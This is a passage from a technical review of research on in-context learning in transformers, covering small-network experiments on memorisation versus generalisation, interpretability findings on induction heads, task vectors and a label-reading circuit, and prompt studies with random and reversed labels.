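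With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer behaved like the memorising predictor and did badly on new tasks. As the number of tasks grew, it became more like ridge regression. The effect of training on more sequences per task reversed somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. Below this threshold, it made the network more like the memorising predictor, and above it, more like ridge regression, although memorising would have achieved a lower training loss. The Bayesian derivation assumes that training reaches the minimum loss, but these networks could solve new tasks because they did not reach it.

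The threshold roughly doubled when the number of coefficients doubled. This growth is slow compared with that of the number of lists needed to cover the space of possible tasks, which is exponential. A smaller network had a lower threshold, between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks, which fits the idea that memorising requires capacity.

In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) varied how much the training tasks differed. Each task was a direction in ten-dimensional space, and all the training directions lay within an angle φ of a fixed one. Networks trained with φ below about 120° did well only on directions inside that region. Above 120°, they did about equally well on all directions, including those opposite the centre of the training region. With noisy examples, the change came at about 135°.

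In ten dimensions, a region with an angle of 120° covers about 94 per cent of the sphere of possible directions. However, the threshold was about the same in three dimensions, where the region covers 75 per cent, and networks trained on regions as narrow as 45° showed some ability with directions outside them.

Goddard and colleagues also combined the two kinds of diversity, using between 4 and 2,048 tasks. Networks trained on few tasks memorised them. Those trained on many tasks from a narrow region could solve new tasks only from that region. Only networks trained on many tasks from a wide region generalised everywhere. However, networks trained on a narrow region beat ordinary least squares on familiar kinds of task when examples were few. All the new tasks were linear functions, like the training tasks. Goddard and colleagues point to other studies in which transformers failed on tasks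 at right angles to all the training tasks, or when the relation between inputs and outputs itself changed.

### Training a general learner

In *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers*, Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2022) tested more directly whether training can produce a general learner. They made a large number of tasks from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. For each task, they multiplied the pixel values of every image by the same random matrix and shuffled which label went with which digit. The resulting images look like noise to a person, but a random projection roughly preserves distances, so two threes still tend to be more alike than a three and a seven. Because each task has its own matrix and labels, learning what a three normally looks like doesn't help, and the network has to compare each new image with the labelled ones in its context.

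The number of training tasks again determined what the network learned. With few tasks, it memorised them all: it answered correctly from the first image and did not improve as it saw more. With more tasks, it used the examples to identify which training task it faced, but failed on new ones. From about 8,192 tasks, it also learned new tasks from their examples. Near the transition, at about 6,000 tasks, almost every repeated run either memorised or generalised.

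They then took networks trained only on transformed MNIST and tested them on other image collections. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on the hundredth image, after 99 labelled examples. All five collections have ten classes, so chance is 10 per cent.

| Learner | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | KMNIST (Japanese characters) | CIFAR10 (photographs) | SVHN (house numbers) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
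| Transformer | 73.7 | 62.2 | 53.4 | 19.4 | 14.6 |
| LSTM | 25.4 | 28.1 | 18.1 | 12.1 | 11.1 |
| Gradient descent on the examples | 70.3 | 50.8 | 37.9 | 14.8 | 10.2 |
| VSML (symmetries built in by hand) | 79.0 | 68.5 | 54.7 | 24.1 | 17.5 |

The transfer from digits to clothing is impressive. In a separate comparison, a network trained on transformed clothing images did no better on clothing than one trained on digits. But results on photographs and house numbers were much closer to chance, and the gradient descent baseline is fairly weak because it trained a classifier without hidden layers and used each example only once.

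Accuracy on CIFAR10 rose to about 45 per cent when the images first passed through a network pretrained on photographs. The learning procedure the transformer acquired is therefore fairly general, but it needs many examples unless it can build on relevant knowledge. It is also general only within limits, since every task is to assign one of ten labels to an input of fixed size, and a rule such as "give the label of the most similar example" would work fairly well on all of them.

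Kirsch and colleagues found that performance depended more on how much information a network could carry forward from earlier examples than on its number of weights. Transformers do well by this measure because attention keeps a key and a value for every example at every layer. Training was difficult, however, and in one experiment the loss hardly moved for about 35,000 steps before dropping sharply. Using the same label order in part of each batch removed this plateau, so having something easy to memorise helped the network start learning. Kirsch and colleagues suspect that language also contains such easy material.

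### Four strategies in a two-layer transformer

These studies show when networks memorise or generalise, but not how. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, traced the mechanisms in a two-layer transformer trained on Markov chains, which are random processes where the next state depends only on the current one. Each chain had ten states and a table of the probabilities of moving between them. The researchers drew K tables at random and generated all the training sequences from them.

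The network can generalise by using only the statistics of the current sequence. It can also memorise, which here means identifying which of the K chains produced the sequence and applying that chain's stored table. Either approach can use the frequencies of single states or of neighbouring pairs, which gives four strategies.

A chain with three states might produce the sequence A B A B C A B A. Half of the states are A, so counting single states makes A the likeliest next state. Counting pairs gives a better prediction, B, because the sequence ends in A and B followed all three earlier As. The ideal predictor for an unknown random chain adds one to each pair count and gives B a probability of 4/6. A memorising network would instead find the stored table that best fits the sequence and read off the row for A. This takes fewer observations, but it works only if the chain was in the training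 set.

Gibson and colleagues found a separate circuit for each strategy. In the table, "feedforward block" means the part of a layer that processes each position separately.

| Strategy | First layer | Second layer |
|---|---|---|
| Generalise from single states | Attention averages all states evenly; the feedforward block turns the frequencies into a prediction | Plays no essential part |
| Memorise, using single states | Attention computes the same average; the feedforward block combines it with the current state | The feedforward block helps retrieve the stored probabilities |
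| Generalise from pairs | Attention copies the preceding state into each position | Attention finds positions whose preceding state matches the current one and averages the states there |
| Memorise, using pairs | Attention copies the preceding state; the feedforward block encodes each pair | Attention averages the encoded pairs; the feedforward block turns this average and the current state into a prediction |

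The circuit that generalises from pairs is an induction head that averages over every match. Gibson and colleagues call the circuit that memorises from pairs a task recognition head, and the average it computes a task vector. To find the circuits, they disrupted the connections between components one at a time and measured how much the predictions changed. They also took the task vector from a sequence produced by one chain and inserted it while the network was processing a sequence from another. The network then predicted according to the first chain's table, which is good evidence that the later layer uses the vector to select the chain.

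The task recognition head can also generalise. A simplified version of the network with no induction head predicted well on new chains when it had trained on enough chains and had a task vector of about 100 numbers, enough to hold a ten-by-ten table. So finding a task vector in a language model would not prove that the model is only recognising a task from its training.

### Two thresholds with different causes

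Every network began by counting single states. Networks trained on fewer than about 94 chains then memorised, first from single states and gradually from pairs of states. Networks trained on more chains kept counting single states for a while, then quite suddenly began to generalise from pairs.

The change is sudden because the induction head has two parts, each of little use without the other. An earlier head copies the preceding state, and a later head matches on that copy. Gibson and colleagues analysed a simplified transformer and found small statistical biases that strengthen both parts from the start. For example, a random chain is slightly more likely than average to return to the state it was in two steps earlier, which favours attention to the preceding position. Once both parts are strong enough, the loss falls steeply. The theory predicts that the wait before this drop grows roughly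 as N/log N for sequences of length N, and experiments with simple gradient descent confirmed this.

The threshold at 94 chains depends on which circuit learns to predict well first, an induction head or one that memorises the chains. An induction head takes about the same time to form however many chains there are, but memorising takes longer with more chains. The circuit that predicts well first gets more influence on the output and therefore more of the gradient, which hinders the other's development. Near the threshold, the outcome depended on chance differences between runs. Of 64 networks trained on 94 chains, some formed an induction head early and others never did.

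To test this explanation, Gibson and colleagues slowed the learning of the induction head, which roughly doubled the threshold. Speeding up memorising, by telling the network which chain had produced each sequence, raised the threshold about tenfold.

With between 94 and about 7,000 training chains, the networks first generalised to new chains but lost this ability as they memorised the training chains, much as in Singh and colleagues' experiment. The time before memorising took over grew roughly as 1/(7,000 − K)², where K is the number of training chains, so halving the distance to 7,000 roughly quadrupled it. Above 7,000, the network should generalise indefinitely. The 7,000 figure is an extrapolation, and another estimate, based on the share of chains that the networks memorised, was about 5,000.

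Limited capacity probably causes this upper threshold. In the simplified network, removing one hidden layer from the block that decodes the task vector lowered the threshold tenfold, while adding a layer to the block that encodes the pairs made almost no difference. The network seems to have more difficulty storing and retrieving thousands of tables than telling the chains apart.

### A trade-off between fit and complexity

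Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, predicted which strategy a network would use without examining its weights. They treated training as a gradual comparison between a memorising predictor M and a generalising predictor G. After N training steps, the log odds in favour of memorising are

γN^(1−α) (L_G − L_M) − log 2 · (C_M^β − C_G^β)

L is each predictor's average loss on the training tasks, and C is its complexity, estimated as the compressed size of its code and the data it needs. The constants α, β and γ describe how the network learns. Memorising fits the training data better, so the left-hand term grows with training. But the memorising predictor must list all the tasks, so its complexity penalty rises with the number of tasks. The penalty dominates early in training, when networks generalise, but the better fit can outweigh it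 later and lead them to memorise.

With only these three constants fitted to the networks' outputs, the formula closely matched transformers on regression, classification and predicting balls drawn from urns. For regression, it explained on average 97 per cent of the variance in their predictions. It also correctly predicted that the time before generalisation fades grows more than proportionally with the number of tasks, although the last networks measured took longer than predicted.

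This casts some doubt on the threshold reported by Raventós and colleagues, who found that networks above it only became more like ridge regression with further training. In the urn experiment, Wurgaft and colleagues saw a slow drift towards memorising even with many tasks, so some apparent thresholds may be the point where the drift is too slow to notice. But if Gibson and colleagues are right about capacity, a network of a given size also has a real limit.

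The two explanations also differ over what decides the outcome. When Gibson and colleagues slowed down the induction head, the threshold moved, even though the complexity of the two predictors and their fit to the data stayed the same. Wurgaft and colleagues could account for this by refitting their constants, which depend on how the network learns. Their formula therefore summarizes the results very well, but the circuit experiments explain more about how those results arise.

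### From small networks to models trained on the web

The main strength of these experiments is that the researchers controlled the training data. Nobody can retrain a frontier model dozens of times to test the effect of making rare words common. The experiments on small networks show that clustering, rarity and diversity can each cause in-context learning, and that ordinary next-item prediction is enough to produce it. They can't show how much each property contributes in a model trained on the web, where all three occur together.

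The thresholds don't transfer either. They range from 94 chains to tens of thousands of regression tasks, and they change with the size of the network and the length of training. Raventós and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't clear how to divide web text into tasks. Translating French and translating Spanish could count as one task, two, or thousands of smaller ones.

Memorising and generalising are also easier to separate in small networks. Most practical uses of a language model probably combine stored knowledge with information from the prompt, as in the "plim" and "dask" reviews, and a model could be good at using one but poor at using the other.

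The new tasks in these experiments also come from the same family as the training tasks, such as another Markov chain or another set of coefficients. Even Kirsch and colleagues, who went furthest, used only ten-way image classification. Web text contains a vast number of task families, so a language model may have learned more general procedures than any of these networks, or it may only have learned more families.

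## What happens inside language models when they learn from examples

Researchers can change an open large language model's internal activity while it processes a prompt and observe how its answer changes, even though they can't control what goes into such a model's training. These experiments have shown part of how a model uses a few examples in the prompt to produce an answer.

### Ablation and patching

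Ablating an attention head means removing its contribution. The crudest way is to set its output to zero, as *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025) does. But later layers never received a zero from that head in training, so the model may get worse simply because the input is unfamiliar. Mean ablation avoids much of this problem by replacing the head's output with its average over many prompts, which keeps the head's typical contribution and removes what is specific to the current prompt. With either method, researchers also need to ablate an equal number of randomly chosen heads for comparison, because removing almost any part of a network does some damage.

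Patching uses two prompts that differ in one respect. For example, one version of the review prompt might swap "plim" and "dask" throughout, which also changes the right answer. A researcher runs the model on both versions, then reruns the original with one head's output replaced by that head's output from the swapped version. If the answer changes from "plim" to "dask", that head carries information about which label goes with which kind of review. Patching is more specific than ablation because it preserves everything the two prompts share.

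Many of the effects below are measured in nats, the unit of the natural logarithm. Raising the log-probability of one label relative to another by one nat multiplies the odds in its favour by about 2.7. Raising it by two nats multiplies them by about 7.

### Induction heads

Stories repeat names, and the easiest way to predict a repeated name is to copy it from earlier in the text. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, traced how transformers do this. They used the opening of the first Harry Potter book, where "Dursleys" is split into the tokens "D", "urs" and "leys". An attention head in an early layer copies information about each token into the next position, so the position of "leys" also records that "urs" came before it. When the model reaches "urs" again, an induction head in a higher layer compares it with these records. The best match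 is at "leys", so the head attends there and makes "leys" more probable as the next token.

This works for any tokens, so Olsson and colleagues identified induction heads by testing for it on repeated sequences of random tokens.

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" tracked 34 transformers through training and measured in-context learning broadly, as how much lower the loss was at the 500th token than at the 50th. The difference was under 0.15 nats until the models had processed about 2.5 billion tokens. By 5 billion it had risen to about 0.4, where it stayed for the rest of training, regardless of model size. Induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict the token that followed it, formed in the same short period. On a passage from Harry Potter, the models became much better at predicting the end of "Dursleys" but worse at predicting the first "Mrs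 Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs". Models with one layer, which cannot pass information from one attention head to another, developed neither induction heads nor much in-context learning.

Timing alone can't show that the heads cause the improvement, so Olsson and colleagues also changed the architecture. They replaced the key at each position j with a mixture of its own key and the previous one,

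kⱼ ← σ(α) kⱼ + (1 − σ(α)) kⱼ₋₁

where training sets α and the function σ turns it into a share between 0 and 1. A single layer is now enough for induction, because each key can already contain the preceding token. With this change, one-layer models did learn in context, and deeper models started earlier than before. In small models made only of attention layers, ablating the induction heads removed almost all in-context learning by this measure.

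Olsson and colleagues did not run ablations on their large models. Their argument for these models relied on the similarity between small and large models, and on induction heads forming at the same point in training as in-context learning improved. They had only about 15 snapshots of each large model to establish that timing. They acknowledged that models may instead learn at this point to combine layers in general, so that induction heads and other useful mechanisms appear together. They therefore called the evidence for large models correlational. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of models, likewise reports causal evidence for the attention-only model and a more complex mechanism in larger ones.

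Exact copying can't solve the review prompt, where no review occurs twice, but some induction heads in a model with 13 billion weights also matched by meaning. In one test, each line of the prompt paired a month or a colour with an animal or a fruit and ended in a number for that combination of categories, such as "June grape: 1" and "blue pear: 3". One head, which also copied random sequences, put about 65 per cent of its attention on earlier lines with the same combination as the current line. Olsson and colleagues compare this to a nearest-neighbour method, which finds the most similar earlier case and gives the same answer. This is only a plausible extension of their main result, because they searched for such heads and did not measure how much of the model's in-context learning depended on them.

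### Vectors that stand for a task

If a model works out a task from its demonstrations, it might store the result somewhere before applying it to the question. Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, tested this idea, which they wrote as

T([S, x]) = f(x; A(S))

On the left, the transformer T receives the demonstrations S and the query x together. On the right, a procedure A turns the demonstrations into a vector, and a function f then computes the answer from only that vector and the query.

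The correct answer to the prompt "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →" is "Yellow". Hendel and colleagues replaced "Corn" with another word, "Plum", so that the vector they extracted would not depend on corn. They recorded the residual stream at the last arrow at an intermediate layer and called this the task vector. They then gave the model only "Corn →", without the examples, and replaced its own vector at the same layer with the task vector. Across 18 simple tasks and models of up to 30 billion weights, the models kept about 80 to 90 per cent of the accuracy they had with examples. With neither the task vector nor the examples, they kept only 10 to 20 per cent.

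The vector could even override demonstrations in the prompt. Given demonstrations of turning verbs into the past tense, LLaMA models got 96 per cent right. When the researchers kept those demonstrations but inserted the vector for the "-ing" form, 95 per cent of the answers were correct "-ing" forms. When the demonstrations showed taking the last item of a list and the vector was for taking the first, 78 per cent of the answers were the first item.

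Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, independently found similar vectors and traced them to particular heads. They recorded each head's average output over many correct prompts for a task. They then shuffled the labels in the demonstrations, so that the model could no longer infer the task from the pairings, and replaced one head's output at a time with its recorded average. A head scored highly if this raised the probability of the right answer. They added up the average outputs of the highest-scoring heads (10 out of 448 in GPT-J) to get the function vector for the task.

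They then added this vector to the residual stream about a third of the way up the network. The table shows average accuracy on six tasks, such as finding antonyms, translating English words into French and naming capitals. It includes only questions that the model could answer with ten correct demonstrations, so accuracy here measures how much of that ability the vector restores.

| Model and prompt | Without the vector | With the vector |
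|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, no demonstrations | 5.5% | 57.5% |
| GPT-J, shuffled labels | 39.1% | 90.8% |
| Llama 2 (70 billion), no demonstrations | 8.2% | 83.8% |
| Llama 2 (70 billion), shuffled labels | 52.3% | 96.5% |

The vectors also worked in ordinary sentences. After 'The word "daily" means', GPT-J normally continued with "every day", but with the English-to-French vector it wrote "tous les jours". For five sentence patterns, the antonym vector raised the share of completions containing the right antonym from under 3 per cent to between 46 and 68 per cent.

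A vector taken from a few examples of countries and their capitals lets the model name the capital of a country that wasn't in the demonstrations. The answer must come from the weights, and the vector only triggers the right procedure. Adding the vector in a late layer had little effect, which also suggests that later layers still have to produce the answer. This looks like task recognition, and it resembles what a soft prompt does. As Hendel and colleagues point out, the main difference is that the model computes the task vector in a single pass, while finding a soft prompt takes gradient descent.

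By adding and subtracting vectors, Todd and colleagues could sometimes make a model perform a task they had not demonstrated. In one case, they added the vector for "give the capital of the first country in the list" to the one for "copy the last item" and subtracted the one for "copy the first item". The combined vector made GPT-J name the capital of the last country 60 per cent of the time, compared with 32 per cent after ten demonstrations of that task. But the same method reached only 6 per cent for translating the last word into French, compared with 45 per cent with demonstrations. The method may work only where the model already handles choosing a word and transforming it as separate steps.

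These tasks are all simple, and Hendel and colleagues studied only one-token answers. They also did not establish how a model builds the vector. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that the vector is a linear combination of the demonstrations.

### Which heads matter for accuracy

Induction heads and function vectors were now rival explanations of the same ability. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compared them in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion weights. In each model, Yin and Steinhardt picked the 2 per cent of heads that behaved most like induction heads and the 2 per cent that contributed most to function vectors. Seven models had no head in both groups, and in the others the overlap was 5 to 15 per cent. But a typical function-vector head behaved more like an induction head than about 90 per cent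 of all heads did, so the two groups were related.

This similarity probably misled earlier researchers. When Yin and Steinhardt ablated induction heads without sparing the top function-vector heads, accuracy with ten demonstrations fell more than when they ablated random heads. When they spared the top function-vector heads, ablating induction heads did barely more harm than ablating random ones in models with over a billion weights. Ablating function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still lowered accuracy substantially. In the smallest model, the two kinds of head mattered about equally.

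The result is consistent with what Olsson and colleagues measured. When Yin and Steinhardt instead measured the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in models with over 345 million weights, although the gap narrowed as models grew. Researchers had been using "in-context learning" for both predicting repeated names and picking up a task from examples, but a model can be good at the first without being good at the second.

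Comparing the heads by their effect on few-shot accuracy somewhat favours function-vector heads, because they are chosen for improving answers on few-shot tasks, while induction heads are chosen for their attention on random tokens. Yin and Steinhardt reduced this bias by testing on different tasks from the ones they used to choose the heads.

In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared about 1,000 steps into a training run of 143,000, and function-vector heads appeared at around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads began as strong induction heads and gradually lost that behaviour, but no head changed from a function-vector head into an induction head. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction is a simpler mechanism from which the function-vector mechanism develops. Few-shot accuracy began to rise at around the same time as induction heads appeared, so induction heads, or something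 that forms alongside them, may well support the early improvement. Yin and Steinhardt did not block induction heads during training, which would test this directly.

### A circuit for "plim" and "dask"

A vector that triggers a known procedure cannot explain how a model answers the review prompt, because no procedure in the weights connects "plim" with good food. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, studied almost the same task, using short sentences and arbitrary labels, in three models with three to four billion weights: Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. Unless another model is named, the numbers below are for Qwen, which has 36 layers.

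The prompt has four reviews, labelled "dask", "plim", "dask" and "plim", followed by the query, "The dessert alone was worth the trip". The model has to store which kind of review each label followed. At the position of the first "dask", the residual stream already contains the label. About twenty attention heads in the middle layers, which Gao and Gao call writers, attend from there back to the words of the review and add its class, in this case complaint. Each label position then works like an entry in a memory, with the class of the review as its key and the label as its value.

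Most text contains no demonstrations, so copying an earlier word after every arrow would usually be a mistake. Sixteen heads in the early layers detect whether a label has appeared before, as happens here with "plim" and "dask", which each occur twice. Other heads carry this signal to the final arrow, where it acts as a gate for the heads that read the labels. Without the signal, those heads put most of their attention on the first token of the prompt. A head's attention must add up to one, and this token, called an attention sink, receives whatever is not placed elsewhere.

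Meanwhile, two heads in layers 22 and 23 add a code for the class of the query, praise, at the final arrow. About ninety reader heads in the upper layers compare this code with the stored keys, attend mainly to the two positions labelled "plim" and copy that label. The share of a reader's attention that goes to matching labels is

m = n eᴸ / (n eᴸ + (N − n) + S)

N is the number of demonstrations, and n is the number with the same class as the query. L measures how much better a matching label scores than a non-matching one, and S is the combined pull of all other positions, especially the first token. In the review prompt, N is 4 and n is 2. With L at 2, the "plim" positions get 22 per cent of the attention when the gate is closed and S is 50, and 68 per cent when the gate opens and S falls to 5. The values of L and S are invented, but the tenfold fall in S is realistic. In three strong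 readers, adding the gate signal cut the pull of the first token relative to a matching label by a factor of about 6 to 38.

Heads in the last six layers use much of the information the readers have collected to raise the probability of "plim". The readers also give more weight to recent labels, and a group of 24 heads, the brakes, offsets this by lowering the probability of whichever label came last. Here that label is "plim", so the brakes slightly lower the probability of the right answer, though they would help if the query were a complaint.

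### The evidence for the circuit

Gao and Gao measured most effects by the margin, which is the log-probability of the correct label minus the log-probability of the other label. The table gives the main results for Qwen.

| Intervention | Change in margin (nats) | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Patch the label positions in layers 21–29, from a prompt where one demonstration's sentence belongs to the other class | −2.35 | −2.87 for changing the sentence itself |
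| Patch two query heads, from a prompt with a query of the other class | −0.53 | −1.33 for changing the query itself |
| Patch 20 readers, from a prompt where one demonstration's sentence belongs to the other class | −1.08 | −1.80 for changing the sentence itself |
| Ablate 20 readers | −0.74 | +0.02 for random heads |
| Ablate 24 brakes | +1.39 | +0.22 for random heads |

Two further experiments separated the effects of keys and values. Swapping the labels throughout the prompt changed the margin by 7.18 nats, and 86 per cent of that change passed through the values at the label positions in layers 21 to 29. Changing one demonstration's sentence instead affected the margin through the keys. In the eight sharpest reader heads, patching the keys lowered the margin by 0.55 nats, while patching the values raised it by 0.10. Replacing a sentence with another of the same class made almost no difference,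 so the answer depends on the sentence's class rather than its wording.

No single reader head is essential. Ablating the most important one changed the margin by only 0.09 nats, because no head directly adds more than about 0.2 nats to the answer. When Gao and Gao ablated 17 of 20 readers and amplified the other three fourfold, they recovered less than half of the loss, so the ablated heads must have carried some information that the other three lacked.

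The evidence for the gate is the weakest part of this account. Accuracy does depend on repetition, and was about 20 per cent with one demonstration per class, 60 to 80 per cent with two and 96 per cent with six. But ablating the sixteen heads that detect repeats removed only about half of the difference in the gate signal between prompts with and without repeated labels, and the source of the other half is unknown. In SmolLM3, ablating the equivalent heads raised the margin instead of lowering it as expected. Llama's gate was weaker, and Llama gave a label on 67 per cent of prompts with no repeated label, compared with 10 per cent for Qwen. The evidence for the readers was stronger, since patching 20 of them reproduced the whole effect of changing a sentence in SmolLM3 and about half of it in Llama.

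To test whether the named heads were enough, Gao and Gao replaced the output of every other head at the final position with typical values. A set of 79 heads preserved about 60 per cent of the margin. Adding 110 more raised the margin above that of the untouched model, partly because many of the replaced heads normally reduce it. The final set of 189 heads, about a sixth of Qwen's 1,152, is enough for reading the labels. The test gives little evidence about how the model stores them, because every earlier position ran as normal.

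Gao and Gao limit their account to tasks with two classes, short sentences and at most twelve demonstrations. Their attention formula, fitted on prompts with twelve demonstrations, predicted too much attention to matching labels when there were eighteen. They found the same parts in Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 8 billion weights, and the attention heads identified in the 4-billion base model performed the same function in its instruction-trained version. They have not tested long instructions or larger models.

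### When a rule in the prompt has no effect

A model can also contain information that doesn't determine its answer. *A Mechanistic Analysis of In-Context Learning and Out-of-Context Hallucination* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studied this in three models with seven to eight billion weights. Some prompts contained written rules, such as an instruction to answer in a particular format, and others contained factual evidence.

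They ran each model on two prompts that differed only in the rule, for example one asking for the data format JSON and one asking for a bulleted list. They then added the difference between the two internal states to the run with the wrong rule. This restored the original choice of next token 98 per cent of the time, and the same test with evidence restored it 81 per cent of the time. A difference without the relevant content restored it 8 per cent of the time for rules and 34 per cent for evidence. So the models had clearly represented what the rule or the evidence specified, in a form that later layers could use.

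The model gets that information by attending to the rule, and must keep doing so as it writes the answer. Chen and colleagues took answers that followed the rule and removed what attention to the rule's text contributed. Only 22 to 32 per cent of the answers still met the requirements, compared with 87 to 100 per cent when they removed the contribution of attention to other text.

They also tried to repair failures by adding the missing contribution back at greater strength. When a model had ignored evidence, adding the contribution at double strength made the supported fact the top choice in 44 per cent of cases. In real examples of hallucination, where a model states something its source does not support, adding it at four times the strength fixed 32.5 per cent of the choices, compared with 5 per cent for a random vector of the same size. In these cases, the evidence had evidently reached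 the point where the model chooses its answer but had too little influence on the choice.

When models failed to follow rules, by contrast, the token that the rule required never became the top choice, even at sixteen times the strength. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the token starting 11 to 19 nats behind, compared with 2 to 6 for evidence. But the added contribution barely changed the margin, so it may not have contained the rule in a usable form at that point. The experiments therefore support "represented but not obeyed" better for evidence than for the rules that the models broke.

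### Retrieval or learning

Gao and Gao conclude that in-context learning is retrieval in the setting they studied, because they found no step that resembles fitting a rule. Retrieval describes well how the model reads its labels, but the model first has to store the new link between "plim" and praise, which is task learning in Pan and colleagues' sense.

The rules a model can learn from examples depend on the classes it already represents. The models never learned some rules, such as whether a word had an even number of letters or what its third letter was, however many demonstrations the prompt contained. A simple linear test could not detect these properties in the models' representations at the arrow. When Gao and Gao wrote the missing class information into the network by hand, accuracy on such prompts rose from 50 to 71 per cent. A rule that assigns "plim" to every review whose third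 word has an even number of letters would probably fail for the same reason. However, these were small models that had to answer with the next token. A model that can write out intermediate steps could count the letters first, and the circuit does not describe that process.

The two kinds of mechanism also seem to suit different tasks. With translation or capitals, the model can compress the demonstrations into one vector and then no longer need them. With arbitrary labels, the model still uses the individual demonstrations late in the network. A model probably uses the vector when it already has a procedure it can select, and the stored labels when it does not, but this comparison is indirect because the studies used different models and tasks.

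The circuit gives limited support to the idea that language models learn in context by gradient descent. The readers compute something close to a vote by similar examples, and a single gradient step from zero does no more than that. But "retrieval" describes this equally well and assumes less, and Gao and Gao saw no sign of later steps that correct earlier errors. Telling apart two clearly separate classes hardly requires such corrections, though, so a language model might still use another method to predict numbers.

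The Bayesian account explains the gate better. When Gao and Gao trained small transformers from scratch, a gate formed only if unrepeated labels were useless for predicting the answer. A Bayesian predictor would also ignore unrepeated labels in that case and use them otherwise.

Qwen3-4B was less confident than an ideal predictor would be. If a predictor starts with no idea how often the labels follow the apparent pattern, and then sees twelve demonstrations that all fit, Laplace's rule gives a probability of 13/14 that the next label will fit too, or odds of 13 to 1. On twelve-demonstration prompts about familiar concepts with arbitrary labels, Qwen3-4B's average margin was about 1.6 nats, or odds of 5 to 1. The margin grew with model size, from 0.3 to 0.6 nats in the smallest Qwen3 model to between 1.9 and 2.4 in the one with 8 billion weights, so larger models may come closer to the ideal.

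The order of the demonstrations also affects the prediction, which would not happen if the model treated them as interchangeable. Rearranging them left the average margin unchanged but shifted the margin by more than a nat on half of the prompts. A likely cause is the readers' bias toward recent labels, which the brakes cancel only on average.

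## Experiments that change the examples in the prompt

Many experiments on in-context learning need only a model's answers, not the access to its weights that let Gao and Gao trace a circuit. Researchers change one thing about the prompt, such as the order of the demonstrations or their labels, and check whether the answers change. This method works even on commercial models whose weights are secret. The best-known of these experiments date from 2021 to 2023. The models they tested are obsolete, so their scores are only of historical interest, but researchers still use their designs.

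### Random labels

Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, gave models 16 demonstrations and replaced each label with one drawn at random from the task's own labels, so a positive film review might be labelled "negative". They tested six language models with 774 million to 175 billion weights, mostly on 26 datasets. They used each model in two ways, comparing either the probability of each label given the text or the probability of the text given each label. In nearly all cases, random labels lowered scores by 0 to 5 points, averaging 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple-choice tasks. Even demonstrations with only wrong labels usually worked much better than none, although they lowered the classification score of GPT-J, a six-billion-weight model, by nearly 10 points compared with correct labels.

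They then removed other features of the demonstrations. Replacing the inputs with unrelated sentences lowered scores by 3 to 16 points in three of four set-ups. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered them by 5 to 16 points when the model had to predict the label. Showing only the inputs or only the labels worked about as badly as showing no demonstrations. The examples therefore seemed mainly to convey the topic, the possible answers and the format. Eight examples worked nearly as well as a larger number, perhaps because a model needs few examples to pick up a format.

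Min and colleagues concluded that their models did not learn new tasks from the prompt, if learning means picking up which label goes with which input. They added that averages hide differences between datasets. For example, random labels lowered GPT-J's score by nearly 14 points on a set of sentences from financial news.

Random labels are also a poor test of whether a model can learn. Suppose an ideal predictor has two possible rules for labelling film reviews, the ordinary one and its reverse. It starts with odds of a million to one in favour of the ordinary rule and assumes that nine labels in ten follow whichever rule is true. Each ordinary label then multiplies these odds by nine, and each reversed label divides them by nine. Among 16 random labels, the two kinds mostly cancel out, so the predictor would switch to the reverse rule on only about 4 per cent of prompts. But seven reversed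 labels in a row would make it switch. In Min and colleagues' experiment, this predictor would appear to ignore the labels even though it learns from them.

### Reversed and invented labels

Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, ran the more revealing test. They gave models 16 demonstrations of each class, reversed a growing share of the labels, and scored the models' answers against the true labels. With every label reversed, a model that followed the demonstrations perfectly would score zero.

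Small models kept giving their usual answers when the labels in the prompt's examples were reversed. The score of text-davinci-002, one of OpenAI's larger models at the time, fell from 90.3 to 22.5 per cent, so it mostly followed the reversed labels. Google's PaLM fell as low as 31 per cent. The 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 fell only to about chance, so the reversed labels disrupted its usual answers without getting it to adopt the new rule.

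Wei and colleagues also tested a version of the "plim" and "dask" problem, replacing the labels with "foo" and "bar". Small models lost far more accuracy than large ones. When the task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, PaLM stayed near chance with 8 and 62 billion weights but did much better with 540 billion.

Another task used no language beyond the labels. Each input was a list of 16 whole numbers, and the label depended on whether a hidden linear formula gave a result above or below a threshold. After 32 examples, the largest version of Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code, beat chance by 19 percentage points, while smaller versions beat it by at most 9. With 100 test questions, guessing has a standard error of 5 points, so only the largest model's result is clearly better than luck.

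Familiar meanings kept some influence in other models. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) reports that LLaMA and Falcon usually did significantly worse with reversed labels than with ordinary ones, even at the longest prompts tested. In Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion weights, Gao and Gao connect the ability to follow reversed labels with the brake heads, which restrain word meaning more strongly as that ability increases.

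Training on instructions made the models better at learning new labels but worse at reversing familiar ones. With "foo" and "bar" as labels, the instruction-trained version of the smallest PaLM scored 9.6 points higher than the original. With reversed labels, none of the instruction-trained versions fell below chance. A model that keeps to the ordinary meaning of "negative" may therefore still be good at learning new labels. Keeping to the ordinary meaning is also more useful for most users, since a prompt full of reversed labels is more likely to be a mistake than a request.

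### How model size and task choice reconcile the results

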